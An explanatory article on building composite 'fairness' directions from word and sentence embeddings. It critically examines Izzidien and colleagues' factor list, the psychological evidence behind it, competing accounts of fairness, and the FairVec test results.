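# Representing fairness and other composite social concepts as directions in embeddings

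## How a direction in an embedding can stand for a concept

A language model represents each word it processes as a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. It also computes vectors for longer texts and for its own intermediate steps. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word, a sentence or a longer text. A concept sometimes corresponds to a direction among these vectors, much as north is a direction on a map. The further a text's embedding lies along that direction, the more of the quality the text has. Researchers have found such directions for size, temperature, gender and pleasantness.

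Fairness, in the everyday sense of a fair wage or a fair refereeing decision, is harder to represent because it has several parts. One published approach adds up directions for simpler concepts, including responsibility, benefit, joy and reward, and uses the sum to represent fairness. This procedure yields a number whatever the sum captures, so the main question is whether that number measures fairness or something easier to measure, such as how pleasant a text sounds.

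### Where the numbers come from

Word embeddings come from counts of which words occur near which others. The linguist J. R. Firth stated the underlying idea in 1957: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". A training program reads billions of words and adjusts every word's vector until the vectors reproduce the pattern in the counts. Two words can end up close without ever occurring together. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which will lie near each other if both tend to appear near "work" or "job".

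Word vectors compress statistics about the text they are learned from. One recent set, made with Stanford University's GloVe method, represents each of 1.2 million words with 300 numbers, learned from 220 billion words and word pieces. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), such vectors keep the strongest patterns in a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, corrected for how common each word is.

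This procedure makes no reference to values, but the vectors pick up evaluations because people use different surrounding words when they write about things they like and things they dislike. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) measured how much nearer the names of flowers and insects were to a list of pleasant words than to a list of unpleasant ones. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 on a measure that cannot exceed 2. The effect was similar for musical instruments compared with weapons (1.53) and for European American first names compared with African American ones (1.41). The word lists come from an older psychological test and include "honest", "loyal" and "freedom" as pleasant words and "abuse", "jail" and "poverty" as unpleasant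 ones, so this standard measure of pleasantness already includes moral and social judgements. The same mechanism should place "unfair" near words used in complaints and "fair" near words used to express approval. A fairness direction may work because of this association, which is also the reason to be suspicious of it.

Embeddings of this older kind give each word one fixed vector, so "fair" has the same vector whether the text is about a trial, hair or a village fair. Large language models also start with a fixed table of vectors, and Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that its entries do not depend on any particular input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector of every token (a word or piece of a word) based on the surrounding text. A token's vector at one of these layers is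 called a hidden state, and the hidden state for "fair" can differ between "a fair trial" and "fair hair".

A ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers has 320 hidden states, so representing the sentence as one vector requires selecting or combining them. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's hidden state at one middle layer. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer) averages the hidden states of all tokens at the last layer, a common way to make a sentence embedding, which is a single vector for a whole text. Companies such as OpenAI also offer models that output only a sentence embedding.

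### Measuring along a difference

A vector with two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the arithmetic is the same for 300 numbers or 8,000. Four definitions are enough:

- The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
- The dot product of two vectors, a · b, is what results from multiplying them place by place and adding up: a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …
- Their cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction), and it ignores how long the vectors are.
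- The projection of a onto b is the part of a that lies along b, the shadow that a casts on the line through b. Its length, with a sign, is a · b divided by the length of b. If a has length 1, this equals the cosine similarity.

Suppose a model places "beneficial" at (0.9, 0.2) and "harmful" at (−0.7, 0.2). Subtracting "harmful" from "beneficial" gives the difference (1.6, 0). A test text at (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its dot product with the difference is 0.96. Dividing by 1.6, the length of the difference, gives a cosine of 0.6, so the text leans towards the beneficial end.

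Subtracting one vector from the other is useful because it removes the 0.2 they share in second place. Suppose the second number records something the two words have in common, such as belonging to formal talk about consequences. A text at (0, 1) has plenty of this shared quality and is neutral between benefit and harm. Its cosine is 0.22 with "beneficial" and 0.27 with "harmful", which would make it a little of both. Its cosine with the difference vector is 0, as it should be for a neutral text.

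Words with opposite meanings have much in common. Stanford NLP gives the example of "man" and "woman", which are opposites but also similar, since both describe human beings. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) treats this as a known limit of learning from co-occurrence, because a model that registered only which words occur together would place antonyms as close to each other as synonyms. Nearness to the word "fair" is therefore a poor measure of fairness, because many texts near "fair" discuss the same subject as texts near "unfair" and so are near both words.

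The same cancellation occurs in GloVe's vectors because of how they are trained. Training pushes the dot product of two word vectors towards the logarithm of the probability that the words occur together. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the dot product of (ice − steam) with a third word's vector approximates the logarithm of how many times more often that word accompanies "ice" than "steam". This ratio is large for "solid" and small for "gas". It is close to 1 for "water", which accompanies both, and "fashion", which accompanies neither, so their dot products with (ice − steam) are close to 0.

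*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why different word pairs have nearly parallel differences, so that king − queen resembles man − woman. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine), each of which independently affects which words appear near the word. Switching one attribute then changes the logarithms of the word's co-occurrence probabilities by the same amount, whatever its other attributes are. The pattern survives even when researchers remove the pairs themselves from the text, so it depends on how the words co-occur with other words in general. The assumption of independence may hold for gender, but it is less obviously true of fairness, if what makes a punishment fair differs from what makes a price fair.

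Subtracting one word's embedding from another's removes only what the two words share. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their place in a pack of cards. Similarly, "fair" has senses to do with hair, weather and fairgrounds that "unfair" lacks, so these remain in "fair" minus "unfair". The usual remedy is to average over several pairs, in the hope that the irrelevant differences vary from pair to pair and average out.

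Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, built a "size" scale from the nine vector differences between {large, big, huge} and {small, little, tiny}, and built sixteen other scales the same way. Words that look interchangeable to a reader gave noticeably different directions. On average, a difference had a cosine of only 0.53 with the mean of the other eight on its scale, though this was higher than its average cosine of 0.10 with the mean for a different scale.

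The zero of the scale is also unreliable, so a positive score alone does not show that a text is on the beneficial side. Adding (0.5, 0) to every vector in the worked example leaves the difference at (1.6, 0) but moves the test text to (1.1, 0.8). Its cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.81, although its relation to the other texts has not changed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the general case, in which a common offset cancels in a difference but not in a cosine, unless one first subtracts the average vector.

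With those cautions, the method works surprisingly well. Kozlowski and colleagues built 28 scales, each from ten pairs of antonyms, in the fixed embeddings of Google's Gemma models. They compared the positions of 301 words on these scales with the ratings of American survey respondents, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. They had to leave out one of the survey's scales that is relevant to fairness, "deserving–undeserving", because the language has too few suitable antonym pairs to build a direction from.

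### The linear representation hypothesis

In certain models, the difference between two word vectors puts certain other words in a sensible order. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formulates this compactly, treating a hidden state as the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. The hidden state for a sentence about a fair wage would be the sum of a vector for fairness, a vector for wages, and vectors for the other concepts encoded.

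In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take two dimensions. Other studies have found spirals and concentric layers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature that failed. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

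How accurately a classifier can read a model's hidden states can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model that learned the board game Othello, simple classifiers identified black and white stones correctly 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When researchers used the categories "my" stones and "your" stones instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent. Likewise, if researchers can't find a direction for "fair", the model may be storing some neighbouring distinction.

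Even when a model has a direction for a feature, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that the direction can drift across layers or languages. It also warns that directions are rarely at right angles to one another, so moving along one usually means moving along others too. Methods also differ in what they look for. Yao and colleagues distinguish the shift in a vector when a concept changes from the set of weights that best reads the concept off. A difference between opposites estimates the shift, while a trained classifier estimates the weights. Both are lists of numbers of equal length, but they need not point the same way.

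### Readable, organised, used

Writers often conflate three claims about directions: that a concept can be read from the vectors, that the vectors are organised by it, and that the model uses it.

A concept is readable if a simple rule, such as a dot product, can recover it, for example when scores along a difference vector match human ratings. This is the weakest of the statements, because a concept may be recoverable from the thousands of numbers in a hidden state even if it accounts for a tiny share of the variation between texts.

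Vectors are organised by a concept if it is one of the main ways in which they differ. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for such organisation in the middle layers of two Llama models, using 32 directions such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. If the directions were all at right angles, any three dimensions would account for about 9 per cent of the variation among them. The top three accounted for more than 45 per cent in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger, and the leading one corresponded closely to good versus bad. Fairness may therefore be readable from the vectors only because they are organised by good and bad, and fair things are mostly good.

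To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along that direction and see how the output changes. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one direction at a time to the hidden states of a word and asked the model to describe the word. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, made the answer "soft" more likely, and such side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. Probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states, show only that a feature can be read from a hidden state. As Lee and colleagues stress, this cannot establish that the model relies on the feature for its output.

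### What makes fairness composite

Temperature and size are comparatively easy to represent as directions. People who disagree about whether a horse is bigger than a tiger disagree about a single quantity, so one line from "small" to "large" can represent all their positions. Grand and colleagues studied only features that a line can represent and acknowledged that others might need more dimensions. Social categories are the obvious candidates. Kozlowski and colleagues, who used black − white as their direction for race, noted that race has several dimensions and that hispanic − white or hispanic − black would capture other meaningful relations.

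A concept is composite when it depends on parts that can vary separately. Two people may agree on every fact about a pay scheme and still disagree about its fairness, because one looks at who worked hardest and the other at who needs the money. If a composite concept is represented as a weighted sum of directions, a text's dot product with the sum is the weighted sum of its dot products with the parts, so a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a text that scores 0.8 on benefit and −0.4 on responsibility gets the same total as one that scores 0.2 on both. We can't tell from the vectors alone whether people trade the parts off this way.

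### Two senses of "fairness"

Most AI research with "fairness" in the title is about whether a system treats groups of people alike, rather than the concept of fairness itself. The direction in *FairSteer* concerns this equal treatment. *FairSteer* gave models questions such as this one: a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and who was the secretary? The text does not say, so "unknown" is the unbiased answer and "the woman" is the stereotyped one. Linear classifiers distinguished the hidden states behind the two kinds of answer with over 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers. Schröder and colleagues, also writing about fairness, tested whether simple classifiers can detect which gender, ethnicity or other identity group a text concerns. Linear classifiers mostly did as well as more flexible ones.

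Neither result is evidence about whether a model represents the unfairness of a landlord who keeps a deposit without cause, which is a concept in the text that doesn't involve a demographic group. A score could rank such cases as people do and still be biased against a group, for example by giving a story a lower score when the tenant's name is one that the training text associates with unpleasant words.

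## Deciding what fairness consists of

Building a composite direction starts with a list of parts. If merit is missing from the list, no choice of weights will reliably add it back. The list of responsibility, benefit, joy and reward comes from Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*. They looked to psychology experiments for the factors people use when they judge something to be fair, rather than starting from a philosophical definition.

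### From dictator games to a list of factors

Most of these experiments were dictator games. One person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to another person, who cannot refuse the offer or retaliate. Dictators who give must therefore have some reason other than fear of refusal or retaliation.

Izzidien and colleagues relied on Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study for the main causes. It pooled 20,813 trials from 25 years of dictator games. They report that, apart from age, the strongest positive influences on giving in two-person games were the recipient's need and legitimacy, meaning whether someone had earned the money. Engel estimated that deserving recipients got about 9 percentage points more of the money, and recipients who had earned it got about 13 points more. Dictators who had earned the money gave about 17 points less.

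Izzidien and colleagues next reduce need and legitimacy to responsibility. Experimenters had described recipients with phrases such as "he relies on you", which suggests a responsibility to help. Talk of having worked for the money suggests a right to it. Izzidien and colleagues argue that one person's right implies that someone else has a responsibility, a standard idea in legal philosophy, so responsibility can stand for both need and legitimacy.

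They support this with experiments that varied responsibility directly:

- Cryder and Loewenstein (2012) compared dictators who alone decided a recipient's outcome with dictators who shared that responsibility. Sole responsibility raised the chances of giving by a factor of 3.03 in a test with 80 observations, according to Izzidien and Stillwell (2021), in *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness*, an earlier version of the same review. (The factor is probably a ratio of odds.)
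- Brañas-Garza (2007) added the sentence "Note that he relies on you" to the instructions, and selfish behaviour almost vanished.
- Hamman and colleagues (2010) let dictators delegate the decision to an agent. Dictators generally preferred to delegate, and recipients got much less.

The other four factors are benefit or harm to the recipient, benefit or harm to the wider public, joy or pain, and reward or punishment. Their basis is weaker. Izzidien and colleagues introduce them with the word "intuitively", as things a person has to perceive before a sense of responsibility can arise. They cite several studies for each factor, but no meta-study that picks out these four over other candidates.

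Most of the list also predates the review. Izzidien (2021), in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*, had already scored single verbs with responsibility, benefit, joy and reward, which he derived from an argument about how cooperation evolved. Only public benefit was new in the later list. The dictator-game research therefore seems to have supported a list that mostly existed already, which is weaker evidence than if the list had come from the research.

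### Does the argument hold?

A dictator game measures how much people give, which can be less than they think is fair. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators earn either $10 or $40 in a quiz and then divide it anonymously. Almost all of them gave nothing (92 per cent of the low earners and 97 per cent of the high earners). We can't tell from the amounts whether they thought it fair to keep what they had earned or stopped caring about fairness once nobody could identify them.

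Giving also depends on details that have no obvious bearing on what is fair. Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis and found it robust with one important exception. Engel had missed a significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it.

In one study in the review, Van Dijk and Vermunt (2000) did ask participants about fairness, specifically how responsible they felt for sharing the money fairly. Dictators felt more responsible than players whose offers the other side could reject. But responsibility here is a motive for sharing fairly. To act on it, participants must already have some idea of what a fair share is, so the result does not show that responsibility is part of that idea.

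Merging need and legitimacy into responsibility causes a further problem, because the two can conflict. Eckel and Grossman (1996) observed that people do not share more of their earned income with those in greater need, which other researchers have attributed to a sense of entitlement. A measure can represent that conflict only if it has separate factors for need and entitlement.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. In the experiments, it mostly means that an outcome depends on someone or that they have a duty to help. The factor direction contrasts responsible with irresponsible conduct, a sense closer to prudence. A bank that refuses risky loans acts responsibly in this sense, whether or not it treats applicants alike.

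The four intuitive factors are not all clearly parts of fairness. Something has to be at stake before anyone asks whether a decision was fair, but higher stakes don't make it fairer, so a precondition for judging fairness need not be part of it. Izzidien and colleagues describe the emotional factor as how much joy or pain is involved, which is intensity, but their scale runs from joyous to sad and so measures whether the event was pleasant. Reward and punishment can't come from the dictator game, since the game excludes punishment by design. Placing punishment at the unfair end is also odd, because Izzidien and colleagues give a court convicting a criminal as an example of a typically fair act.

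The list has no separate factors for equality, merit or impartial procedure. This is surprising, because the review cites an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2013) in which perceptions of fairness depended on a combination of egalitarian motives and entitlement. The finding is one of the few in the review about perceived fairness rather than generosity, and it suggests two factors that the list omits.

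Izzidien and colleagues also cite a finding that dictators in less industrialised countries share more, and they connect this to a stronger sense of responsibility there. The evidence is mixed. Engel's own estimates for developing countries and indigenous societies are close to zero, and *Social preferences across different populations* describes experiments in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers.

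Izzidien and colleagues do not claim to measure any specific type of fairness, and they accept that the list may be incomplete, mentioning guilt as a possible addition. The list arguably fits prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that help other people, better than it fits fairness. The two overlap, but a manager who gives the whole department's bonus to a friend makes someone richer and happier without being fair.

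### Other lists

In 1975, the psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished three principles for dividing things. Equity gives people shares in proportion to what they contributed, equality gives everyone the same share, and need gives more to those who lack more. He thought groups tend to prefer equity when they care most about productivity, equality when they care most about good relations, and need when they care most about their members' welfare. On this account, no single mixture of the three is correct, because the right principle depends on the group's purpose.

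All three principles concern who gets what, which researchers call distributive justice. Researchers who study workplaces add procedural justice, which concerns how people make decisions, including whether they apply the same rules to everyone, use accurate information and allow appeals. Many also add interactional justice, which concerns whether the people affected receive respect and an honest explanation. Employees can accept a bad outcome if they trust the process, and favouritism can make them resent even a good one.

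Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory about the concerns behind moral judgements in general. Its first version had five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Its founders have never insisted on a fixed number. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) say a foundation should be common in people's judgements of third parties, trigger automatic emotional reactions, appear widely across cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an existing evolutionary model. The first criterion is relevant here because a text-scoring tool is also meant to score other people's conduct.

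The account of fairness in moral foundations theory has changed more than once. According to the encyclopedia article *Moral foundations theory*, economic conservatives complained that the original version missed their idea of fairness as proportion rather than equality. Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, responded by adding a liberty foundation and making fairness mainly about proportionality. Atari and colleagues instead replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. They define equality as intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as intuitions about rewarding people in proportion to their merit or contribution.

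They tested the split between equality and proportionality with a new questionnaire, given to 3,902 people in 19 countries. People's scores on the two had an average correlation of only 0.21, which suggests that they are separate concerns. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium, or practically none, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

This is good evidence that a single number can't summarise which principles of fairness people value. It is less direct evidence about texts, because the questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse principles, not how they would judge a particular event. The two foundations also may not cover all of fairness. Some early items, including one about laws ensuring that everyone is treated fairly, didn't clearly fit either foundation, and the final questionnaire has no fairness scale for them.

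### One bonus, several verdicts

Suppose a team of three earns a bonus of £9,000. Ana did half the work, Ben a third and Carla a sixth. Their manager gives each £3,000. If the manager had divided the money in proportion to work done, Ana would have received £4,500, Ben £3,000 and Carla £1,500. The table shows the results of applying the definitions to both divisions by hand.

| Standard | £3,000 each | Divided by work done |
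|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, benefit, joy and reward (Izzidien and colleagues) | Positive, since all three gain and receive a reward | Positive, for the same reasons |
| Equity (Deutsch) | Unfair to Ana, who is £1,500 short | Fair |
| Equality (Deutsch) | Fair | Unfair to Carla |
| Need (Deutsch) | Depends on who needs the money | Depends on who needs the money |
| Procedural justice | Depends on how the manager decided | Depends on how the manager decided |
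| Interactional justice | Depends on how the manager treated the team | Depends on how the manager treated the team |
| Equality and proportionality (Atari and colleagues) | High on equality, low on proportionality | Low on equality, high on proportionality |

The factors of Izzidien and colleagues barely distinguish the two divisions, although a team would argue about which to choose. Ana might be less joyful about the equal split and Carla more so, but their joy doesn't show which division is fairer. Deutsch's principles and the two foundations do separate the divisions, but they don't combine into an overall judgment. Adding equality to proportionality with equal weights would not help much, because both divisions could get the same middling total.

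Even the better lists need checking against the case at hand. The questionnaire by Atari and colleagues has an item that describes this bonus almost exactly: people who work towards a common goal should share the rewards equally, even if some worked harder. It was the weakest of the six equality items. Its loading, which measures how closely answers to an item follow the factor it belongs to, was 0.38, compared with 0.52 to 0.88 for the others. Most of the others concern equal incomes or resources across society. Someone can apparently want a more equal country without wanting equal bonuses in their team, so a direction built from statements about national income might do badly on office disputes.

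### Contested concepts

More research may not settle which list is correct. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that, for certain concepts, disputes about the use of the word are genuine, rest on respectable arguments and still have no resolution. His examples include art, democracy and the Christian tradition.

He set out four conditions that such a concept must meet. First, it expresses approval of some achievement. Second, the achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole. Third, people can rank those parts in different orders without contradicting themselves. Fourth, the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. He added that the concept is contested because each side knows others use it differently and has at least some appreciation of their criteria.

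Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The game has no points or referees, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in fast bowling, and others in direction, height, swerve or spin. No one can bowl with speed alone, so every team must give each factor some importance, but supporters disagree about how much each should count. In terms of embeddings, the supporters accept the same factor directions but weight them differently.

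Fairness seems to meet Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, and *Tulkintoja olennaisesti kiistellyistä käsitteistä*, a Finnish article on how later writers have interpreted Gallie, gives social justice as an example. The disagreement is partly political. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives and conservatives both value proportionality, but progressives give priority to care and especially equality. Weighting equality heavily therefore moves the measure towards the progressive view of fairness. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the view that all parts matter equally is itself a position in the dispute.

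Gallie anticipated the objection that the teams may only think they are playing the same game, and that "the champions" may be a confusing label for several different achievements. He replied that they are contesting one championship if their styles all derive from an original way of playing that every team recognises as the model. The objection applies to fairness as well. It is unclear whether equality and proportionality have such a model in common, and the low correlation between them is compatible with their being two separate concepts that share a word.

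If they are separate concepts, it makes sense to build and report a measure for each. If they are parts of one contested concept, someone must still choose and defend the weights used to combine them into a single total.

People who disagree about what fairness consists of can still agree on some cases. Three volunteers sorted Izzidien and colleagues' 200 test sentences into fair and unfair, and all three agreed with the intended label every time. Judging a sentence such as "the prisoner murdered the inmate" doesn't require choosing between equality and merit. A fixed list may work well on sentences like this, but that would not be evidence that it can handle the bonus.

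### Content validity

Psychologists use the term content validity for how well the parts of a measure cover its intended concept without bringing in other things. A list of fairness's components can fall short by leaving out merit, or by including joy, which raises the score of an event that is pleasant but no fairer than another. People have to judge content validity by comparing the parts with a definition of the concept. High accuracy on test sentences can't replace that comparison, because the sentences may have the same gaps as the list.

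Atari and colleagues wrote a definition of each foundation and drafted 116 items to match. Over several rounds they cut these to 90, 71, 50 and then 36, using statistical tests, participants' comments and their own judgment of whether the remaining items still covered each foundation's range. They included both virtues and vices, so that proportionality covers punishing cheaters as well as rewarding merit. Izzidien and colleagues represented each factor with one pair of phrases that they wrote themselves, and they acknowledge that deriving the wording from the texts would have been better.

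Someone building a fairness direction for pay decisions could work in the same order without running a study in 19 countries. They would write down which kinds of fairness the score should cover, then ask people who disagree about pay, including some who favour equal shares and some who favour merit, what the list leaves out. Before computing any embeddings, they could also test the list on a pair of cases like the two divisions of the £9,000, to see whether it gives a reason to score them differently.

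## Building a fairness direction from simpler ones

Two studies have turned a list of factors into a working direction. Izzidien (2021) scored single verbs, and Izzidien and colleagues (October 2022) scored whole sentences. The models they used are now old, but someone building a fairness direction today would follow the same steps and face the same difficulties in testing it.

### A formula for verbs

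Izzidien called his direction FairVec. It is the sum of four differences:

FairVec = (responsibility − irresponsibility) + (joy − pain) + (beneficial − harmful) + (liberty − prison)

Each word stands for its GloVe vector of 300 numbers, so FairVec also has 300 numbers. The vectors came from web text with 840 billion words and word pieces and a vocabulary of 2.2 million. A verb's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and FairVec. A positive score counts as fair and a negative one as unfair.

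Izzidien defined a fair act as one that people would accept if someone did it to them, a version of the golden rule. Deserved punishment is the obvious difficulty for this definition, and he discussed it using the example of a speeding driver. The driver doesn't want a ticket but does want other people to slow down on the street where his children live, so to be consistent he has to accept the ticket as fair. A score for a single verb can't reflect this reasoning, because the verb has the same vector whether or not the driver was speeding. Izzidien acknowledged this general limitation, noting that "killed" is the same word when a man kills a taxi driver and when he kills the weeds in his garden.

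The last pair in the formula was originally "reward" minus "sanction". Izzidien replaced it because "liberty" and "prison" are more common in everyday language and because "sanction" can mean permission as well as punishment. But "liberty" is a political ideal and "prison" is a building, so they have less in common than "beneficial" and "harmful", and their difference probably still contains some politics and architecture. He gave no results for the original pair, so it is unclear whether the change helped.

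Adding the differences lets a large amount of joy make up for a lack of responsibility. Izzidien compared the addition to narrowing down the overlap in a Venn diagram, but an act has to meet every condition to be in the overlap. He also concluded that responsibility filters the other factors, so that gain and joy are praiseworthy only if the act is responsible. Filtering this way would need a rule other than addition, such as refusing to call any act fair if its responsibility score is below some minimum.

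### What each pair added

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) chose the test verbs in *The Moral Choice Machine* to list things that people generally think one should or shouldn't do. They took about 20,000 verbs from Google News embeddings made with Word2Vec, measured how much closer each verb was to a set of positive words than to a set of negative ones, and kept the 50 verbs at each end as "Dos" and "Don'ts". Nobody labelled the verbs as fair or unfair. The positive and negative words, listed in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019), include "joy" and "prison", which are also two of the eight words in FairVec, so a good result was likely from the start.

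Izzidien began with a shortlist of 34 verbs. He took 33 of them from this list and added "rape" for comparison with "murder". The 18 Dos included "thank", "welcome", "hug" and "brunch", and the 16 Don'ts included "slander", "poison", "miscount" and "murder". He built up the sum one pair at a time:

| Pairs in the sum | Result on the 34 verbs |
|---|---|
| liberty − prison | "damage" and "disarticulate" (to separate bones at a joint) come out as fair |
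| + responsibility − irresponsibility | "damage" still comes out as fair |
| + beneficial − harmful | "damage" is now just on the unfair side, but some errors remain |
| + joy − pain | All 34 verbs are correct, and "murder" now scores below "slander" and "contaminate" |

He took this as evidence that people judge fairness by several factors and that no single pair is enough. The results are consistent with that, but he added the pairs in only one order. Four pairs can be combined in 15 ways, counting each pair alone, and he plotted seven of them. He added "joy" minus "pain" last, and it removed the remaining errors, so this pair may account for most of the sum's accuracy, and a sum without "liberty" minus "prison" might have done just as well.

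The improvement also has an explanation that doesn't require fairness to have four parts. Suppose that each difference consists of a component g that all four share, plus an irrelevant component e of its own. The sum is then:

4g + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)

Adding the differences from the four pairs makes their shared component four times as long as in a single pair. If the irrelevant components are equally long and at right angles to one another, their sum is only twice as long as any one of them, because its length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The shared component is therefore twice as long relative to the irrelevant part as it was in a single pair. It may be fairness, but all four pairs also run from something people like to something they dislike, and adding them would strengthen that contrast too.

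### The test on 188 verbs

Izzidien then used a longer list of 200 verbs, also from Jentzsch and colleagues, and dropped 12 that had no GloVe vector. FairVec classified 180 of the remaining 188 correctly, putting 89 of the 96 Dos on the fair side and 91 of the 92 Don'ts on the unfair side.

He summarised this as an F1 score of 0.957. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low. Precision is the share of verbs classified as fair that were Dos (89 out of 90), and recall is the share of Dos that FairVec classified as fair (89 out of 96).

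The seven Dos on the wrong side were "schmooze", "nuzzle", "preconcert", "unbend", "effuse", "sparer" and "spellbind". Most are rare, and some are hardly ever used as verbs. "Preconcert", for example, is a verb meaning to arrange in advance, but on web pages it is more likely to mean "before a concert". The only Don't on the wrong side was "destroy", which is common and clearly about harm. All eight scores were fairly close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.01, compared with averages of 0.134 for the Dos and −0.134 for the Don'ts.

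The direction separated the two groups of verbs almost perfectly, but it doesn't seem to have ranked them by fairness. "Gangrene" scored lowest (−0.264), below "torture" (−0.253) and "murder" (−0.199). Gangrene is a disease, not an act, so it can't be unfair in Izzidien's sense. "Rearrest" (−0.221) also scored below "murder", although arresting someone again can be entirely justified. The highest score went to "joy", which is itself one of the words in the formula.

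As a check, Izzidien repeated the test with the Google News Word2Vec embeddings. FairVec got 183 of the 188 verbs right, for an F1 score of 0.97, and he took the similar result as a sign of a universal social bias in language. But Jentzsch and colleagues had used the same embeddings to choose the verbs, picking ones that lay near pleasant or unpleasant words, so the result is weaker support than it seems.

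He also tried the plain fair–unfair direction, the vector for "fair" minus the vector for "unfair", on the shortlist of 34 verbs. He plotted its scores but gave no F1 score. The only figure he reported for both directions on these verbs is the correlation with a sentiment analyser, a program that rates how positive a text is, which was 0.85 for FairVec and 0.05 for the plain direction. This correlation does not show how many verbs the plain direction classified correctly.

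### "Boy kick baby happily"

Izzidien next applied FairVec to 18 very short sentences, leaving out words such as "the". He represented each sentence by the sum of its word vectors. If F is FairVec and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words, the score is:

(w₁ · F + w₂ · F + …) ÷ (length of the summed words × length of F)

Every word makes its own contribution to the top line, regardless of the other words. Fifteen of the 18 sentences came out on the side he considered correct. These are six of the scores:

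| Sentence | Score | Correct side? |
|---|---|---|
| boy help baby happily | 0.098 | Yes |
| boy kick baby happily | 0.054 | No |
| boy help baby | 0.047 | Yes |
| boy kick baby | −0.006 | Yes |
| boy kick baby away fire | −0.010 | No |
| footballer kick footballer | −0.050 | Yes |

Changing "help" to "kick" lowers the score by 0.053, but adding "happily" to "boy kick baby" raises it by 0.059, so the adverb affects the score slightly more than the verb does. Most people would think worse of a boy who kicked a baby happily, because his enjoyment makes the act crueller. In the sum, "happily" adds its pleasant associations regardless of which verb it modifies.

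"Boy kick baby away fire" fails for a similar reason. The sentence seems to describe a rescue, but "fire" adds its own associations and can't change what the kick means. "Footballer kick footballer" counts as correct, but it got the lowest score of the 18, well below a boy kicking a baby, even though footballers often kick one another by accident.

Word order doesn't affect a sum, so "boy kick baby" and "baby kick boy" must have the same score. This is a serious problem for fairness, which usually depends on who did what to whom. Izzidien acknowledged the problem and recommended sentence encoders, models that produce sentence embeddings, because they can take word order into account. He suggested testing them on pairs such as a court jailing a criminal and a criminal jailing a court.

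### Five pairs of sentences

Izzidien and colleagues did move to sentence encoders. They wrote a pair of sentences for each of their five factors:

| Factor | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
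| Consequence | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of all ten sentences.
2. Subtract the negative end of each pair from the positive end, which gives five factor directions.
3. Add the five factor directions to get the composite direction.
4. Compute the embedding of a test sentence and its cosine similarity with the composite. A positive result means fair and a negative one unfair.

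No step uses examples that people have labelled as fair or unfair. Izzidien and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a user can see which factors are in the measure and how a sentence scores on each. (They also trained a classifier on the five separate scores, which was more accurate but harder to interpret.)

The wording of the sentence pairs affects how much each factor counts. The cosine with the composite equals a weighted sum of the cosines with the five factors, where each factor's weight is the length of its difference vector divided by the length of the composite. A factor therefore counts for more if the encoder places its two sentences further apart. The researchers put "very" into the responsibility pair because responsibility was the main factor in their review, but an adverb gives a factor more weight only if it moves the two embeddings further apart.

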